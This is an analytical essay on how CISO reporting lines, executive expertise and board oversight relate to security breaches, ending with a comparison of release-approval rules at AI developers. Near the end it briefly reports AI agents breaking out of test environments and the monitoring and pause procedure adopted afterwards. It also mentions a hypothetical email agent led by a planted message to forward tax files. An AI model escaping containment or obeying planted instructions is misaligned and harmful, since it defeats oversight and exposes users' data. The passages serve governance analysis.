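Rank may also explain some of that. According to Hildreth, 44% of CISOs with executive-level titles at companies with more than $1 billion in revenue report outside IT, compared with 36% of all CISOs. Companies that move their CISO out of IT often promote them too, so a comparison of reporting lines is partly a comparison of seniority.

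The survey gives some support to the idea that the reporting line affects budgets. When the security chief reported to the chief executive or board, 25% of respondents said someone above them challenged their budgets, compared with 34% when the chief reported into IT. Forrester also argues that the lower breach figure confirms that companies had not moved their security chiefs because of a major breach, at least in the past 12 months. The figure doesn't confirm this, because a company with one very large breach would still fall outside the band of three to five breaches.

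CSO's *Maybe it really does matter who the CISO reports to* (2014) claimed that companies whose CISO reported to the CIO had 14% more downtime from security incidents and 46% higher financial losses than those whose CISO reported to the chief executive. The article was a reply to John Pescatore, who had argued in a security newsletter that there was "zero real-world correlation" between security and reporting to the CIO.

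The numbers come from a survey that the accounting firm PwC ran with CSO and its sister magazine CIO. According to PwC's *Defending yesterday*, more than 9,600 executives in 115 countries answered online between February and April 2013, after the sponsors emailed invitations to the magazines' readers and PwC's clients. PwC puts the margin of error below 1%, but that covers only chance variation, and people who chose to answer may differ from those who didn't. The CSO article does not say how many companies were in each reporting group or whether it adjusted for their size. If the companies in the group with 46% higher losses were much larger, size could explain the difference.

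To count as a "leader" in PwC's report, a company needed an overall security strategy and a security chief who reported to the chief executive, finance chief, operations chief, risk chief or legal counsel. It also had to have reviewed its security measures in the past year and to know exactly what types of security events had occurred. The 17% of respondents that qualified reported an average cost of $421 per incident, compared with $531 for all respondents.

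Reporting outside IT was one of four conditions, so nobody can tell how much of the difference it explains. PwC also found that leaders detected more incidents, which can lower the average cost per incident without preventing any harm. For example, a company with one $5,000 incident and nine $50 incidents averages $545 per incident if it finds all ten, but $1,040 if it misses five of the small ones, even though the damage is the same.

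Leaders might even have lost more in total. A leader that recorded 27% more incidents than the average respondent would have had slightly higher total losses, because 127 incidents at $421 each cost more than 100 at $531. In the survey, 18% of respondents did not know how many incidents they had had in the past year, up from 9% two years earlier.

TechTarget's *Why the ideal CISO reporting structure is highest level* cites research from the firm Nemertes, which also favours having the CISO report to a top business executive rather than the CIO. The article also warns, more in line with the evidence, that a company without a mature risk programme gains little if the CISO's new boss is inexperienced, short of resources or too far from the company's leaders.

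### How many companies a study would need

*From Oversight to Resilience* (Varghese and Bui, 2026) describes a study in progress that may get closer to the question. The researchers use a language model to extract reporting lines, CISOs' capabilities and companies' ability to respond to incidents from annual reports, and plan to link these to what happened after breaches. The abstract gives no results yet. The study concerns how well companies cope with a breach rather than how often they have one, and the researchers will have to deal with the many annual reports that do not make clear who the CISO's boss is.

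A direct test would be difficult even with perfect records, because serious breaches are fairly rare. Suppose 5% of companies with a CISO inside IT have a serious breach each year, and moving the CISO out reduces this to 4%. A researcher would need about 6,700 companies in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. If the move halved the rate to 2.5%, the researcher would still need about 900 in each.

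The S&P 1500 has far too few companies for the first test and, in a single year, somewhat too few for the second. Adding years helps, but a company's security changes slowly, so five years of records from one company are less informative than one year from five companies. The lack of a clear finding is therefore weak evidence that the reporting line makes no difference. A fall from 5% to 4% would prevent a fifth of serious breaches, but none of the studies so far could have detected it.

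The researcher would also need to know why each company moved its CISO. Companies often reorganize after a breach and spend heavily on security at the same time. If they then have fewer breaches, the new reporting line will look more effective than it was. The researcher could reduce this problem by comparing companies that moved the CISO for an unrelated reason, such as the CIO's retirement, with similar companies that didn't.

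### Equifax

Equifax, which keeps credit records on consumers, is the best-known case of a company with a security chief outside IT. Its security chief, Susan Mauldin, reported to the chief legal officer when hackers stole personal information on 148 million people in 2017, one of the largest data breaches in US history.

KrebsOnSecurity (2018) quotes an analysis by Lance Spitzner of the SANS Institute, a security training organization, on how that arrangement began. About ten years before the investigation, Equifax moved its security chief from under the CIO to the legal department because the two could not work together. Both later left, but the company kept the split when Mauldin and a new CIO, David Webb, took over. Spitzner says the security and IT departments rarely communicated or coordinated.

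The hackers got in through a known flaw in Apache Struts, software that companies use to build web applications. Equifax's policy gave the IT department 48 hours to fix a critical flaw. Staff highlighted the flaw at a monthly security meeting in March 2017, but key senior managers did not attend and there was little follow-up. Defense Daily's *House panel finds massive Equifax breach entirely preventable* reports that IT staff tried to fix the company's systems but left the flaw in one, the Automated Consumer Interview System. Hackers were attacking through that system by May. Equifax's systems remained exposed for 145 days, according to the congressional report quoted in IT World Canada's *Congress report*.

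Equifax also had a tool for inspecting encrypted network traffic, but the tool needed a valid digital certificate, and the one for this system had expired 19 months before the company discovered the breach. The hackers could therefore take data out unseen for 76 days, according to Fortune's *Equifax hack lasted for 76 days, compromised 148 million people* (2018). If someone had surveyed Equifax during the attack, the company would not have reported the largest breach in its history, because it did not yet know about it.

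Republican staff of the House Oversight Committee investigated the Equifax data breach for 14 months and reviewed more than 122,000 pages of documents. *Committee Releases Report Revealing New Information on Equifax Data Breach* (House Oversight Committee, 2018) lists their main findings. They called the breach "entirely preventable" and blamed, among other things, unclear lines of authority in IT management, which left an "execution gap" between writing policies and carrying them out. Equifax had let more than 300 security certificates expire, including 79 for monitoring its most important systems.

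The investigators connected the gap to the security chief's position. Crowell & Moring's *Lessons From the House Report on the Equifax Breach*, a law firm's summary, explains that the report criticized the separation of security from the IT staff who ran the systems, and called the result an "accountability gap". Mauldin did not work for the executive whose staff had to install the fix, and no one below the chief executive was in charge of both. Flavio Villanustre described the same danger when he warned against putting the CISO under the general counsel.

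Blame for the failure was also disputed. The former chief executive, Richard Smith, had told Congress that an employee failed to pass on the warning about the flaw. The report identified the employee as Graeme Payne, a senior IT executive, who called Smith's account a "gross simplification" and said nobody had ever told him to forward such emails. Equifax said it had only a few hours to review the report and had found "significant inaccuracies" in it.

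Equifax would have met the reporting condition in PwC's definition of a leader, because PwC counted legal counsel as top leadership. Mauldin appears in the 2013 report, describing how Equifax trained staff to resist targeted phishing attacks. But one case can't show that reporting outside IT causes breaches, just as the surveys don't show that it prevents them. The investigators also blamed rapid growth and old, custom-built systems that were hard to secure, which would have caused trouble no matter whom the security chief reported to.

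More power for Mauldin might not have stopped the attack either. A security chief who could shut down any system that missed the 48-hour deadline would still have needed to know that this one had missed it. If Equifax had kept an accurate list of the systems that used Struts, the security team could have used that power to take the system offline in March without waiting for IT.

After the breach, Equifax kept its security chief outside IT rather than moving the role back under the CIO. In *How We're Measured*, the company says its CISO now reports directly to the chief executive and that it has invested $1.5 billion in security and technology. The new reporting line and the spending came together, so if Equifax has become harder to break into, nobody can say how much each contributed.

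## Does a more senior or expert voice at the top reduce breaches?

Companies often report fewer breaches when an IT executive sits in top management or when their leaders know technology, though some studies find the opposite. Researchers have studied this more than reporting lines, but they have mostly looked at CIOs, chief executives and directors rather than CISOs. The studies also rely on reported breaches, so a leader who improves detection can make a company look less secure.

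### Senior IT executives

*The Association between Top Management Involvement and Compensation and Information Security Breaches* (Kwon, Ulmer and Wang, 2013) used data from 2003 to 2008 and found that breaches were less likely where an IT executive belonged to the top management team, and where that executive had a higher salary. The salary finding fits the earlier example of a product head whose bonus depended on launching on time, since a salary doesn't depend on that. It could also mean that companies willing to pay for a good IT executive will pay for good security too.

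Pay may also affect which breaches become public. Gao found that companies disclosed breaches to investors sooner when technology executives had higher pay, and later when other executives did. If well-paid technology executives also disclose more breaches, that would raise the number of reported breaches, so it can't explain why Kwon and colleagues found fewer.

Feng and Wang (2019), in *Does CIO risk appetite matter?*, found that companies with more cautious CIOs had fewer breaches, particularly when the chief executive was cautious too. The strength of the link also varied with the CIO's power. This is one of the few breach studies to consider an executive's power, but it does not isolate the power to stop a release. The abstracts of both studies give the direction of the effects but not their size.

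Studies disagree about whether simply having a CIO reduces breaches. *The Impact of Executives’ IT Expertise on Reported Data Security Breaches* (Haislip, Lim and Pinsker, 2021) found that companies with a CIO in top management had fewer breaches of every type it examined from 2005 to 2017. An earlier conference paper by the same researchers, *Do the Roles of the CEO and CFO Differ* (2017), found no link. A study by Smith, Tadesse and Vincent found more breaches at companies that publicly disclose having a CIO, according to Istari's *The impact of CIO characteristics on data breaches*. Those companies may depend more on technology and give attackers more targets.

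D'Arcy (2026) presented a study of CIOs who join other companies' boards, using 17,227 yearly observations from 2005 to 2022. Companies that added an outside CIO to their board became less likely to have a breach, but the CIOs' own employers became more likely to have one. D'Arcy suggests that these CIOs focus on teaching the boards they join while still doing daily work for their employers. Smith and colleagues, by contrast, found that employers had fewer breaches when their CIO sat on an outside board.

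D'Arcy also found that the employer's added risk was smaller if it had a CISO in top management. This is the closest any of these studies comes to showing that a senior CISO reduces breaches. But the finding applies to companies whose CIO is partly busy elsewhere, where a second executive overseeing security may matter more than usual.

### Chief executives who know technology

In 2017, Haislip and colleagues found more breaches at companies whose chief executive had IT expertise, but in 2021 they found fewer. The 2017 paper covered large, medium and small US public companies from 2005 to 2013. It counted executives as experts if they had a degree in computer science, information systems or electrical engineering, or had held an IT job.

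The 2017 results are based on very few breaches. The odds ratios in the table adjust for company size, debt and other differences. A ratio above 1 means that companies with that kind of expertise were more likely to have a reported breach than companies without it.

| | Yearly observations | Reported breaches | Share with a breach | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive with IT expertise | 676 | 12 | 1.8% | 1.7 |
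| Finance chief with IT expertise | 554 | 4 | 0.7% | 0.46 |
| Technology committee on the board | 230 | 5 | 2.2% | 2.9 |
| All companies | 9,633 | 127 | 1.3% | |

Only the result for technology committees is statistically significant at the usual threshold. Haislip and colleagues interpreted the higher figure for expert chief executives as better detection, and the lower figure for expert finance chiefs as better prevention. Both interpretations are possible, but a finance chief who understands technology might instead be better at keeping a breach quiet. They acknowledge that companies with expert chief executives or technology committees might simply suffer more breaches.

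The paper also found no reported breaches at companies that had both a technology committee and an expert chief executive or finance chief, and suggests that these companies were preventing breaches. But at most 40 observations fit that description, and at the average breach rate, 40 observations would include no breaches about 59% of the time.

Chance could therefore explain why the result for chief executives changed direction. If companies with an expert chief executive had been breached at the same rate as the others, their 676 observations would have included about nine breaches, a difference of roughly three from the actual number. The 2021 study added four more years, and a few breaches in those years could have reversed the result.

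The change could also be real but come from better detection. Suppose companies with expert chief executives have 80 breaches in each period, while a similar group without them has 100. In the early years, the first group detects 60% of its breaches and the second detects 40%, so they report 48 and 40. Later, detection improves to 75% and 70%, so they report 60 and 70. The companies with expert chief executives look worse in the first period and better in the second, although they had a fifth fewer breaches in both.

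A third possibility is that the companies already had IT problems when they hired these chief executives. The 2017 paper cites earlier research showing that companies were more likely to hire a chief executive with IT expertise after reporting weaknesses in their IT controls. Such a company might keep having breaches for a few years while the new chief executive fixed its systems.

Company size may matter too. Li, Krause and Withers (2026), in *The Influence of CEO and Board Information Technology Expertise*, studied Fortune 500 companies from 2009 to 2018. They found that a chief executive with IT experience, and directors with ties to technology companies, reduced the likelihood of a breach at larger companies relative to smaller ones, and that each had a stronger effect when combined with the other. An earlier version of the study found that larger companies were more likely to suffer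 a cyberattack, but that the gap shrank when they had such leaders.

Larger companies have more money to act on an expert's advice, but also more bureaucracy to slow them down. The results suggest that the money matters more. They come from comparing larger companies with smaller ones, so they don't show whether an expert chief executive helps at the smaller companies, and even the smallest company in the Fortune 500 is very large.

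### Boards that oversee security

A CISO who loses an argument with the chief executive may be able to appeal to the board, but most boards have nobody who can judge the dispute. *Inexpert Supervision* (Lowry, Vance and Vance, 2025) checked 1,000 randomly chosen US public companies and found that fewer than 15% disclosed having a director with cybersecurity expertise, while all 1,000 disclosed having a financial expert.

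Lowry and colleagues also interviewed 20 directors, five of them security experts, along with 11 executives responsible for security and seven consultants. The non-expert directors received reports, asked questions and attended training, much as the experts did. But the executives and consultants said these directors' questions were often superficial, such as how the company was doing, or prompted by a breach in the news. Some boards relied on the CISO to teach them how to oversee security, which let the CISO shape that oversight. Non-expert directors were also less likely to notice when a CISO left out bad news.

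Expert directors sometimes went beyond their formal duties by meeting the CISO regularly, arguing for a larger security budget, or acting as a go-between with the chief executive. A CISO trying to hold the email agent's launch would benefit from this kind of support.

In Aghion and Tirole's terms, a board that understands little gives the CISO real authority as long as the CISO is the only one advising it. That changes when the chief executive disagrees, because the directors can't check either side's argument. A former director told Lowry and colleagues that most boards can only "assess the credibility of the executives" in front of them. This probably favours the chief executive, whom the directors know better. An expert director could instead ask which files the agent can reach and whether the planted message still works.

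The study did not measure breaches, so it can't show that expert directors prevent them. Security executives, consultants and expert directors also have some interest in saying that boards need more people like them. Still, others have made the same complaint. *Boards Are Falling Short on Cybersecurity* (Proudfoot and Madnick, 2026) argues that boards lack expertise, mistake regulatory compliance for security, and ignore security when they discuss AI.

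*Corporate Cybersecurity Governance* tests whether companies have fewer breaches when a larger share of their directors have IT degrees, using 22,106 yearly observations of 3,811 US public companies from 2010 to 2021. These companies did not have significantly fewer breaches in total. They had fewer breaches involving phishing, badly configured systems or unauthorized access, but no fewer involving malware. The paper suggests that directors with IT degrees make staff more alert. Their companies wrote more about security in annual reports but did not seem to spend more on IT.

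These findings probably depend on very few cases. On average, people with IT degrees held 0.1% of board seats. If a typical board has ten seats, about 1% of the observations, or roughly 220, included one such director. Phishing breaches occurred in 0.3% of all observations, so at the average rate those 220 would have included fewer than one phishing breach. Finding none would not be surprising, even if the difference was statistically significant in a regression.

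### Which companies promote their security chiefs

Companies bring security expertise into top management partly because they worry about breaches. Gao found that companies were more likely to have a CISO in top management, defined as vice president or above, when others in their industry had breaches. When the average number of breaches per peer company was 0.1 higher, the chance of having a senior CISO was 3.4 percentage points higher. The average chance across all companies was 8%. Companies also seemed to copy peers that already had senior CISOs, though the evidence for this was weaker.

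Gao did not test whether a company's own breaches had the same effect. *Corporate Cybersecurity Governance* tested this for directors and found that companies added people with IT degrees to their boards after a breach.

This can make a useful CISO look harmful. In the invented example below, a senior CISO always reduces the chance of a breach by a quarter, but companies at high risk are much more likely to appoint one.

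| | With a senior CISO | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Breach rate at high-risk companies | 6% | 8% |
| Breach rate at low-risk companies | 3% | 4% |
| Share of companies at high risk | 80% | 20% |
| Average breach rate | 5.4% | 4.8% |

Comparing only the averages would make it look as though senior CISOs cause breaches. Adjusting for company size and industry helps, but researchers can't see everything companies know about their own risks, such as a failed audit or a recent attack that nearly succeeded.

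The error can also go the other way. Suppose a company has a 4% chance of a breach every year. If it has one this year and promotes its CISO in response, it has a 96% chance of avoiding a breach next year, even if the promotion achieves nothing. *Corporate Cybersecurity Governance* reports that adding IT-trained directors after a breach led to fewer breaches later, and interprets this as companies learning from failure. To show that, a researcher would have to compare these companies with others that had similar breaches but didn't change their boards.

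### Do senior CISOs slow new products?

Gao, Wattal and Thatcher (2025), in *Chief Information Security Officers on Top Management Teams*, found that companies innovate more with a CISO in top management. Executives who fear that security holds up products might expect the opposite. Gao and colleagues propose that a CISO can remove preventable security risks that would hold back new projects, make it safe to adopt useful but risky technology such as cloud computing, and protect the company's inventions from theft.

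Gao's dissertation contains a detailed earlier version of the study, based on 70,650 quarterly observations of 1,592 companies from 2008 to 2020. Companies with a senior CISO filed about 8% more patents that were later approved, though the plausible range runs from about 0.4% to 17%. The increase was about 15% when the CISO had worked mostly in the same industry. Other CISOs had no clear effect on average, and the estimate was negative in industries where many companies were entering or leaving the market. Security managers below the rank of vice president made no difference. Patenting fell after a senior CISO left.

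One story in the dissertation illustrates how a CISO might help a company adopt new technology. Jason Callahan, later the security chief at the biotechnology company Illumina, once ran security and IT operations at a financial institution that had no wireless network. Auditors disliked the idea of having one, and nobody had found time to work out how to secure it. Callahan saw working that out as part of the job and introduced a network.

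But the dissertation's statistical test did not support this explanation. Gao expected a senior CISO to make less difference at companies already committed to new technology, and found no such pattern. The other two explanations had more support. The published paper identifies technology adoption as one of three mechanisms, so the evidence for it seems to depend on the version of the study.

Gao also tried to rule out the possibility that innovative companies are more likely to appoint senior CISOs. To do this, Gao used only the differences in appointments that could be predicted from breaches and CISO appointments at peer companies. This raised the estimated effect from 0.080 to 4.842, which on the study's logarithmic scale would mean that a senior CISO multiplies a company's patents by more than 100, and that can't be right. The method assumes that events at peer companies affect a company's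 patents only through its own CISO, but a wave of investment in digital technology could increase breaches, CISO appointments and patents across an industry.

Even a reliable link with patents would only partly address the concern about product delays. Companies often file a patent long before they sell a product based on it, so a security team could delay every launch by six weeks without changing the number of patents. The result is still evidence against the idea that senior security chiefs generally stifle new work.

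It provides less evidence about security chiefs who can refuse a launch. Gao's explanation depends on CISOs giving early advice, and the dissertation cites Johnson & Johnson's security chief as saying that a CISO "cannot kill the projects" but can diagnose the risk and suggest how to reduce it. The study therefore supports the early influence that Bryson recommends. A CISO who could also stop projects might affect innovation differently.

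### Testing the power to stop a release

None of these studies measures whether anyone had the power to stop a release. They record job titles, academic degrees, pay, attitudes to risk and board seats. A CISO in top management could have any of the five degrees of authority, from being told the launch date to having a veto. The 2026 studies by D'Arcy and by Li and colleagues don't measure the power to stop a release either, and Gao leaves the CISO's structural power to future research. *What do we need to know about the Chief Information Security Officer?* (Sahin and Vance, 2025), a literature review, describes research on CISOs as "nascent".

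As with reporting lines, researchers could learn more from changes unrelated to a company's security, such as the death or serious illness of a senior CISO. Ordinary resignations are less useful because CISOs may leave when they expect a breach.

Researchers could also compare companies just above and just below the size at which a rule starts to apply. Banks just above the $50 billion threshold for the OCC's heightened standards, for example, should resemble banks just below it in most ways except the rules they follow. If the OCC raises the threshold as proposed, about 30 banks would no longer have to protect their risk executives' independence. That is far too few to detect a change in serious breaches, but researchers could study more frequent events, for instance by measuring how quickly banks fix known security flaws.

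*Corporate Cybersecurity Governance* estimates how directors with IT degrees affect reported breaches. It relies partly on state laws that require companies to disclose breaches, on the grounds that these laws make companies more likely to appoint such directors. This method works only if the laws don't affect reported breaches in some other way, but they can also directly increase the number that companies report.

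The most direct test would be an experiment inside one large software company. Security reviewers could only advise on a randomly chosen half of its launches, but could hold the rest until a named executive overrode them in writing. Independent testers would then attack every released product without knowing which rule had applied, and the company would record how long each launch took. If the power to hold a launch cut the share of products with a serious fault from 30% to 20%, the company would need about 290 launches in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

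Such an experiment would test authority separately from rank, since the same CISO would oversee both groups. It would also show how much the holds delay launches. The company would probably have to exclude its most dangerous launches, because few executives would let chance decide whether anyone could stop those launches.

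## Who can stop a release at the companies that build AI?

Most software companies don't publish their rules for stopping a launch, but several AI developers have. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers with policies on the risks of frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time. METR, a nonprofit that tests such models, introduced the idea behind the policies in 2023. The policies mainly concern catastrophes, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon. They usually wouldn't cover an email agent that forwards tax documents to a stranger, so its launch would depend on the developer's ordinary product rules, which are rarely public.

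### The published rules

At Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, internal experts assess the risks and draft a Risk Report, which other staff criticize. The report and their comments then go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the company's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The version of the policy that took effect on July 8 has these two people make the "ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and on any release plans that follow from it. After deciding, they inform the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic and choose some of its directors.

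The board and the trust must approve the report themselves only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on "marginal risk", the argument that Anthropic's models add little to a danger that other companies' models create anyway. Executives under competitive pressure would find that argument tempting, so it makes sense to require a second approval there.

Anthropic does not explain what happens if the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer disagree. The officer's duties include approving relevant development and deployment decisions, so the officer might be able to block a release that the chief executive wants. But the Responsible Scaling Policy describes the officer only as "a designated member of staff" and gives no protection against dismissal or a pay cut. The OCC's heightened standards give the chief risk executive at a large US bank both protections.

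Anthropic also publishes Risk Reports every three to six months, not with each new model. If it releases a model significantly more capable than the ones it has already analyzed, it must publish a separate analysis of that model's risks. The policy doesn't require the same approval steps for that analysis, so the main check on a launch between reports is the officer's general duty to approve deployments.

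OpenAI's rules are clearer about who wins a disagreement. A staff committee, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews tests of a model's abilities and protections. It can recommend release or stronger protections, or ask for more evidence. The chief executive, or someone they designate, makes every final decision and accepts any remaining risk. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, leadership can also decide without the group taking part, so the group cannot "filibuster". Leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and chooses its chair. The framework doesn't name the members, as *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly* pointed out at the time.

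OpenAI's framework requires a model with "High" capability in a dangerous field to have protections that sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm before the company releases it. The advisory group assesses whether the protections are sufficient, but its assessment is only a recommendation to the chief executive. The group has the final say only on whether an ambiguous case falls under the framework.

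OpenAI's board has more power than the advisory group. Its Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand information, and the board can reverse a decision or order a different course. OpenAI (2025) told governments that the committee oversees major model releases. In September 2024, OpenAI made the committee more independent, and chief executive Sam Altman left it. The company announced then that the committee and the full board could delay a release until it had dealt with safety concerns. Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs the committee, and the OpenAI Foundation has announced that Paul Christiano, who has worked on AI standards for the US government, will join.

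OpenAI's directors also face an unusual limit on what they can consider. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of the company's restructuring, explains that agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware require directors to consider only OpenAI's mission, and not stockholders' financial interests, when they make safety and security decisions. In the earlier example of the product head and the security head, the directors could not take into account the $2 million cost of a late launch. They could still favour releasing a model, since the mission is to make advanced AI benefit humanity and a useful product arguably does that.

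A Launch Review forum at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, approves model releases, while other forums and expert reviewers examine the applications Google builds on those models, according to Google (2026). A separate council on artificial general intelligence includes senior managers and members of the board of Alphabet, Google's parent company.

When a Google DeepMind model reaches certain dangerous levels of capability, staff must also write a safety case, a checkable argument that the severe risks are acceptably low. In February 2025, the company said it would put such a model on general release only if the "appropriate corporate governance body" approved the safety case (Google DeepMind, 2025). That September, it began requiring safety cases for large internal rollouts too, SiliconANGLE (2025) reported. The latest version of the company's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) dates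 from April 17. The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* praises the framework's tougher security standard but calls its new governance section "thin" and says the company still relies on internal judgment with limited outside accountability.

Microsoft, Meta and xAI, the maker of the Grok chatbot, are also on METR's list. Under Microsoft's framework, published in February 2025, staff send test results and a recommendation to the executive officers responsible for AI governance, who decide or delegate the decision. Under Meta's framework, from the same month, research and product teams and a wider group of reviewers examine the remaining risk. A leadership team then approves the model, asks for more tests or requires more protections. xAI's framework of August 2025 assigns particular risks to "risk owners" but does not specify who approves a release. All three documents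 are more than a year old, so the companies may have changed their procedures since.

| Company and date of rules | Prepares the evidence | Recommends | Decides | Who can overrule, and the board's role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Internal experts | The same experts, with comments from other staff | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Board and trust learn of the decision afterwards, but must approve if marginal risk is a major argument |
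| OpenAI, April 2025 and May 2026 | Staff who test models and protections | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or a designate | Board can reverse the decision |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 and 2026 | Staff who write the safety case | Unclear | Launch Review forum or another governance body | Unclear, though some Alphabet directors sit on a related council |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | Staff who test models | The same staff | Executive officers or their delegates | No role in a release set out |
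| Meta, February 2025 | Research and product teams | Reviewers from several fields | A leadership team | No role in a release set out |
| xAI, August 2025 | Company staff | Not set out | Not set out | Not set out |

OpenAI's advisory group barely reaches the second of the five degrees of authority, being consulted, because the chief executive may leave it out. The reviewers at Microsoft and Meta are also at the second degree. xAI's framework doesn't clearly place anyone above the first. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer has something close to a veto if a release needs both the officer's and the chief executive's signatures, but is only an adviser if the chief executive's is enough. Google DeepMind can't be placed confidently, because its forum makes the decision and the company has said little about who sits on it. A safety specialist on the forum could block a launch if decisions had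 to be unanimous, but not if they needed only a majority.

None of the six companies clearly provides for the fourth degree, in which a hold stands unless a named executive overrides it in writing. OpenAI comes closest, because it records the advisory group's reasoning and promises to publish its own reasons for releasing major models. But its chief executive can reject the group's advice without signing a statement that says so.

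### Rules that depend on competitors

A safety team's position is stronger when the company has written down in advance what would stop a release. Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, committed the company to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. The new version separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone.

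Anthropic reasons that if careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful will set the pace, and the careful ones will lose the ability to do useful safety research. It still promises to delay if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the catastrophic risks, it promises to delay until it matches their protections. It also reserves the right to pause at any other time.

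The argument about competitors is reasonable, but the change weakens anyone at the company who wants to stop a release. Under the first policy, that person could point to a missing protection and the rule that required it. Now they would usually have to persuade the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer that the risks outweigh the benefits. The rules also change often. Anthropic has issued nine versions of the policy, five of them between February and July 2026. The board must approve each version after consulting the trust.

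OpenAI has a similar exception. If another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable protections, OpenAI may reduce its own, provided that this doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, that it says publicly what it is doing, and that its protections remain stronger than the other developer's. OpenAI limits such exceptions more tightly than Anthropic does, but requires fewer people to approve them.

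### Where the security team comes in

The security team has almost no formal role in these release decisions. Anthropic's policy doesn't mention a chief information security officer (CISO). OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* on May 28 to explain how it meets new AI laws. The framework lists the CISO among several people who may propose changes to the document, including the head of preparedness, the general counsel and the chief compliance officer. For release decisions, it refers readers to the Preparedness Framework, under which the advisory group makes recommendations and the chief executive decides.

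Both companies expect the security team to protect the model from thieves and saboteurs. OpenAI describes encrypting the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), restricting access to them and screening staff. Anthropic's security plans from 2024 include an Executive Risk Council to oversee security programs and a requirement that the security team review changes to the computing infrastructure (Anthropic, 2026). The team could indirectly hold up a launch by delaying a change to the systems a model runs on, but the plans do not let it decide whether the model is fit for release.

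The security team could have more influence through the security conditions a release must meet. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires security practices for models with High capability, including formal security reviews, attempts by testers to break in, and approval by several people for changes to critical infrastructure. If the CISO reported that one of these was missing, the advisory group would have a strong reason to object, but its objection would still go to the chief executive as advice.

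OpenAI gives its security staff clearer power to stop work during training. In the summer of 2026, the company learned that AI agents had broken out of its test environments, and tightened its monitoring. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the new procedure. Automated systems monitor the models and are meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. If a model seems to have crossed a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. The teams then have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

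This resembles the third degree of authority, because the work stops before senior people finish arguing about it. Putting the burden of proof on those who want to continue is better than asking the security team to prove that something is wrong. But the procedure covers training runs, tests and some internal use, not the decision to launch. OpenAI also doesn't specify whether the security team can pause the work when the research team objects, or who can restart it.

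Outside security experts have an advisory role. Coulton (2025), in *OpenAI*, reported that the company planned a Frontier Risk Council, through which experienced cyber defenders and security practitioners would work closely with its teams.

Some authority over security may belong with customers. *Final Authority in AI Governance* (Wang, 2026) accepts that developers should control the release of dangerous models, but argues that the organization using an agent should have the final say over what the agent does. Although the developer knows the model best, the customer knows what its own data is worth and has to deal with the consequences. Under this arrangement, the customer's executives and CISO would decide whether to connect the email agent to tax documents. The argument is weaker for individual consumers, who have no CISO and depend on the developer's choices.

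### The GPT-4 test in India

In 2022, Microsoft and OpenAI shared a Deployment Safety Board, which was supposed to review powerful models before release. The New York Times reported in June 2024 that Microsoft had tested a version of its Bing search engine in India in 2022, and that some OpenAI employees believed it contained the then-unreleased GPT-4. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the newspaper he had heard that Microsoft ran the test without the board's approval. He said the board then learned that Bing was behaving strangely towards users and did nothing to stop a wider rollout.

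Microsoft at first denied that the test had used any OpenAI model. It later acknowledged that Bing had mixed in results from an early version of the model that became GPT-4, and that the safety board had not reviewed the test beforehand but approved it later. The central claim is well supported. Kokotajlo's claim that the board did nothing is weaker, because he was repeating what others had told him. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that OpenAI's independent directors found out about the missing approval when an employee stopped one of them in a hallway after a board meeting.

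In a 2023 statement for the UK's AI safety summit, OpenAI called GPT-4 "the first eligible deployment" for the board's review. That is compatible with the India test only if OpenAI did not count a small experiment with real users as a deployment. The case shows how a company can get round an approval rule without openly defying anyone. Microsoft had a copy of the model and could connect it to Bing, and the safety board had no technical way to prevent that.

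OpenAI has since closed part of this gap. Its framework covers new models and significant changes in how the company makes existing models available, and the advisory group decides doubtful cases. But the group can decide whether a test counts only if someone tells it about the test.

### A pause in training and a release

The strongest public evidence that OpenAI can stop its own work comes from August 2026. The company paused one kind of training for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. It described "great cost and delays" to its research. OpenAI said only that "we" made these decisions, so outsiders can't tell whether the security team imposed the pause, the safety team asked for it, or the chief executive ordered it.

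OpenAI determined on August 7 that an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability, the highest in its framework. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed this on September 1, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the model's release on September 3. By then the company had known about the likely rating for almost four weeks, and it said it had significantly strengthened the protections against harmful cyber actions before the release.

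OpenAI was less careful about following its own timetable for updating the rules. In April 2025, it wrote that it expected to update the Preparedness Framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. On August 18, 2026, eleven days after finding that Astra might be at that level, it still described the update as future work. OpenAI had not promised to finish the update by then, but staff most needed settled rules about who could hold a release when a model might be at the Critical level.

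### Staff who disagree

Several employees raised concerns publicly in the autumn of 2026. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both companies, resigned from Anthropic and accused the laboratories of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads work at Anthropic on testing whether models behave as intended, stayed but said the company did not yet have a plan for keeping far more capable systems under control.

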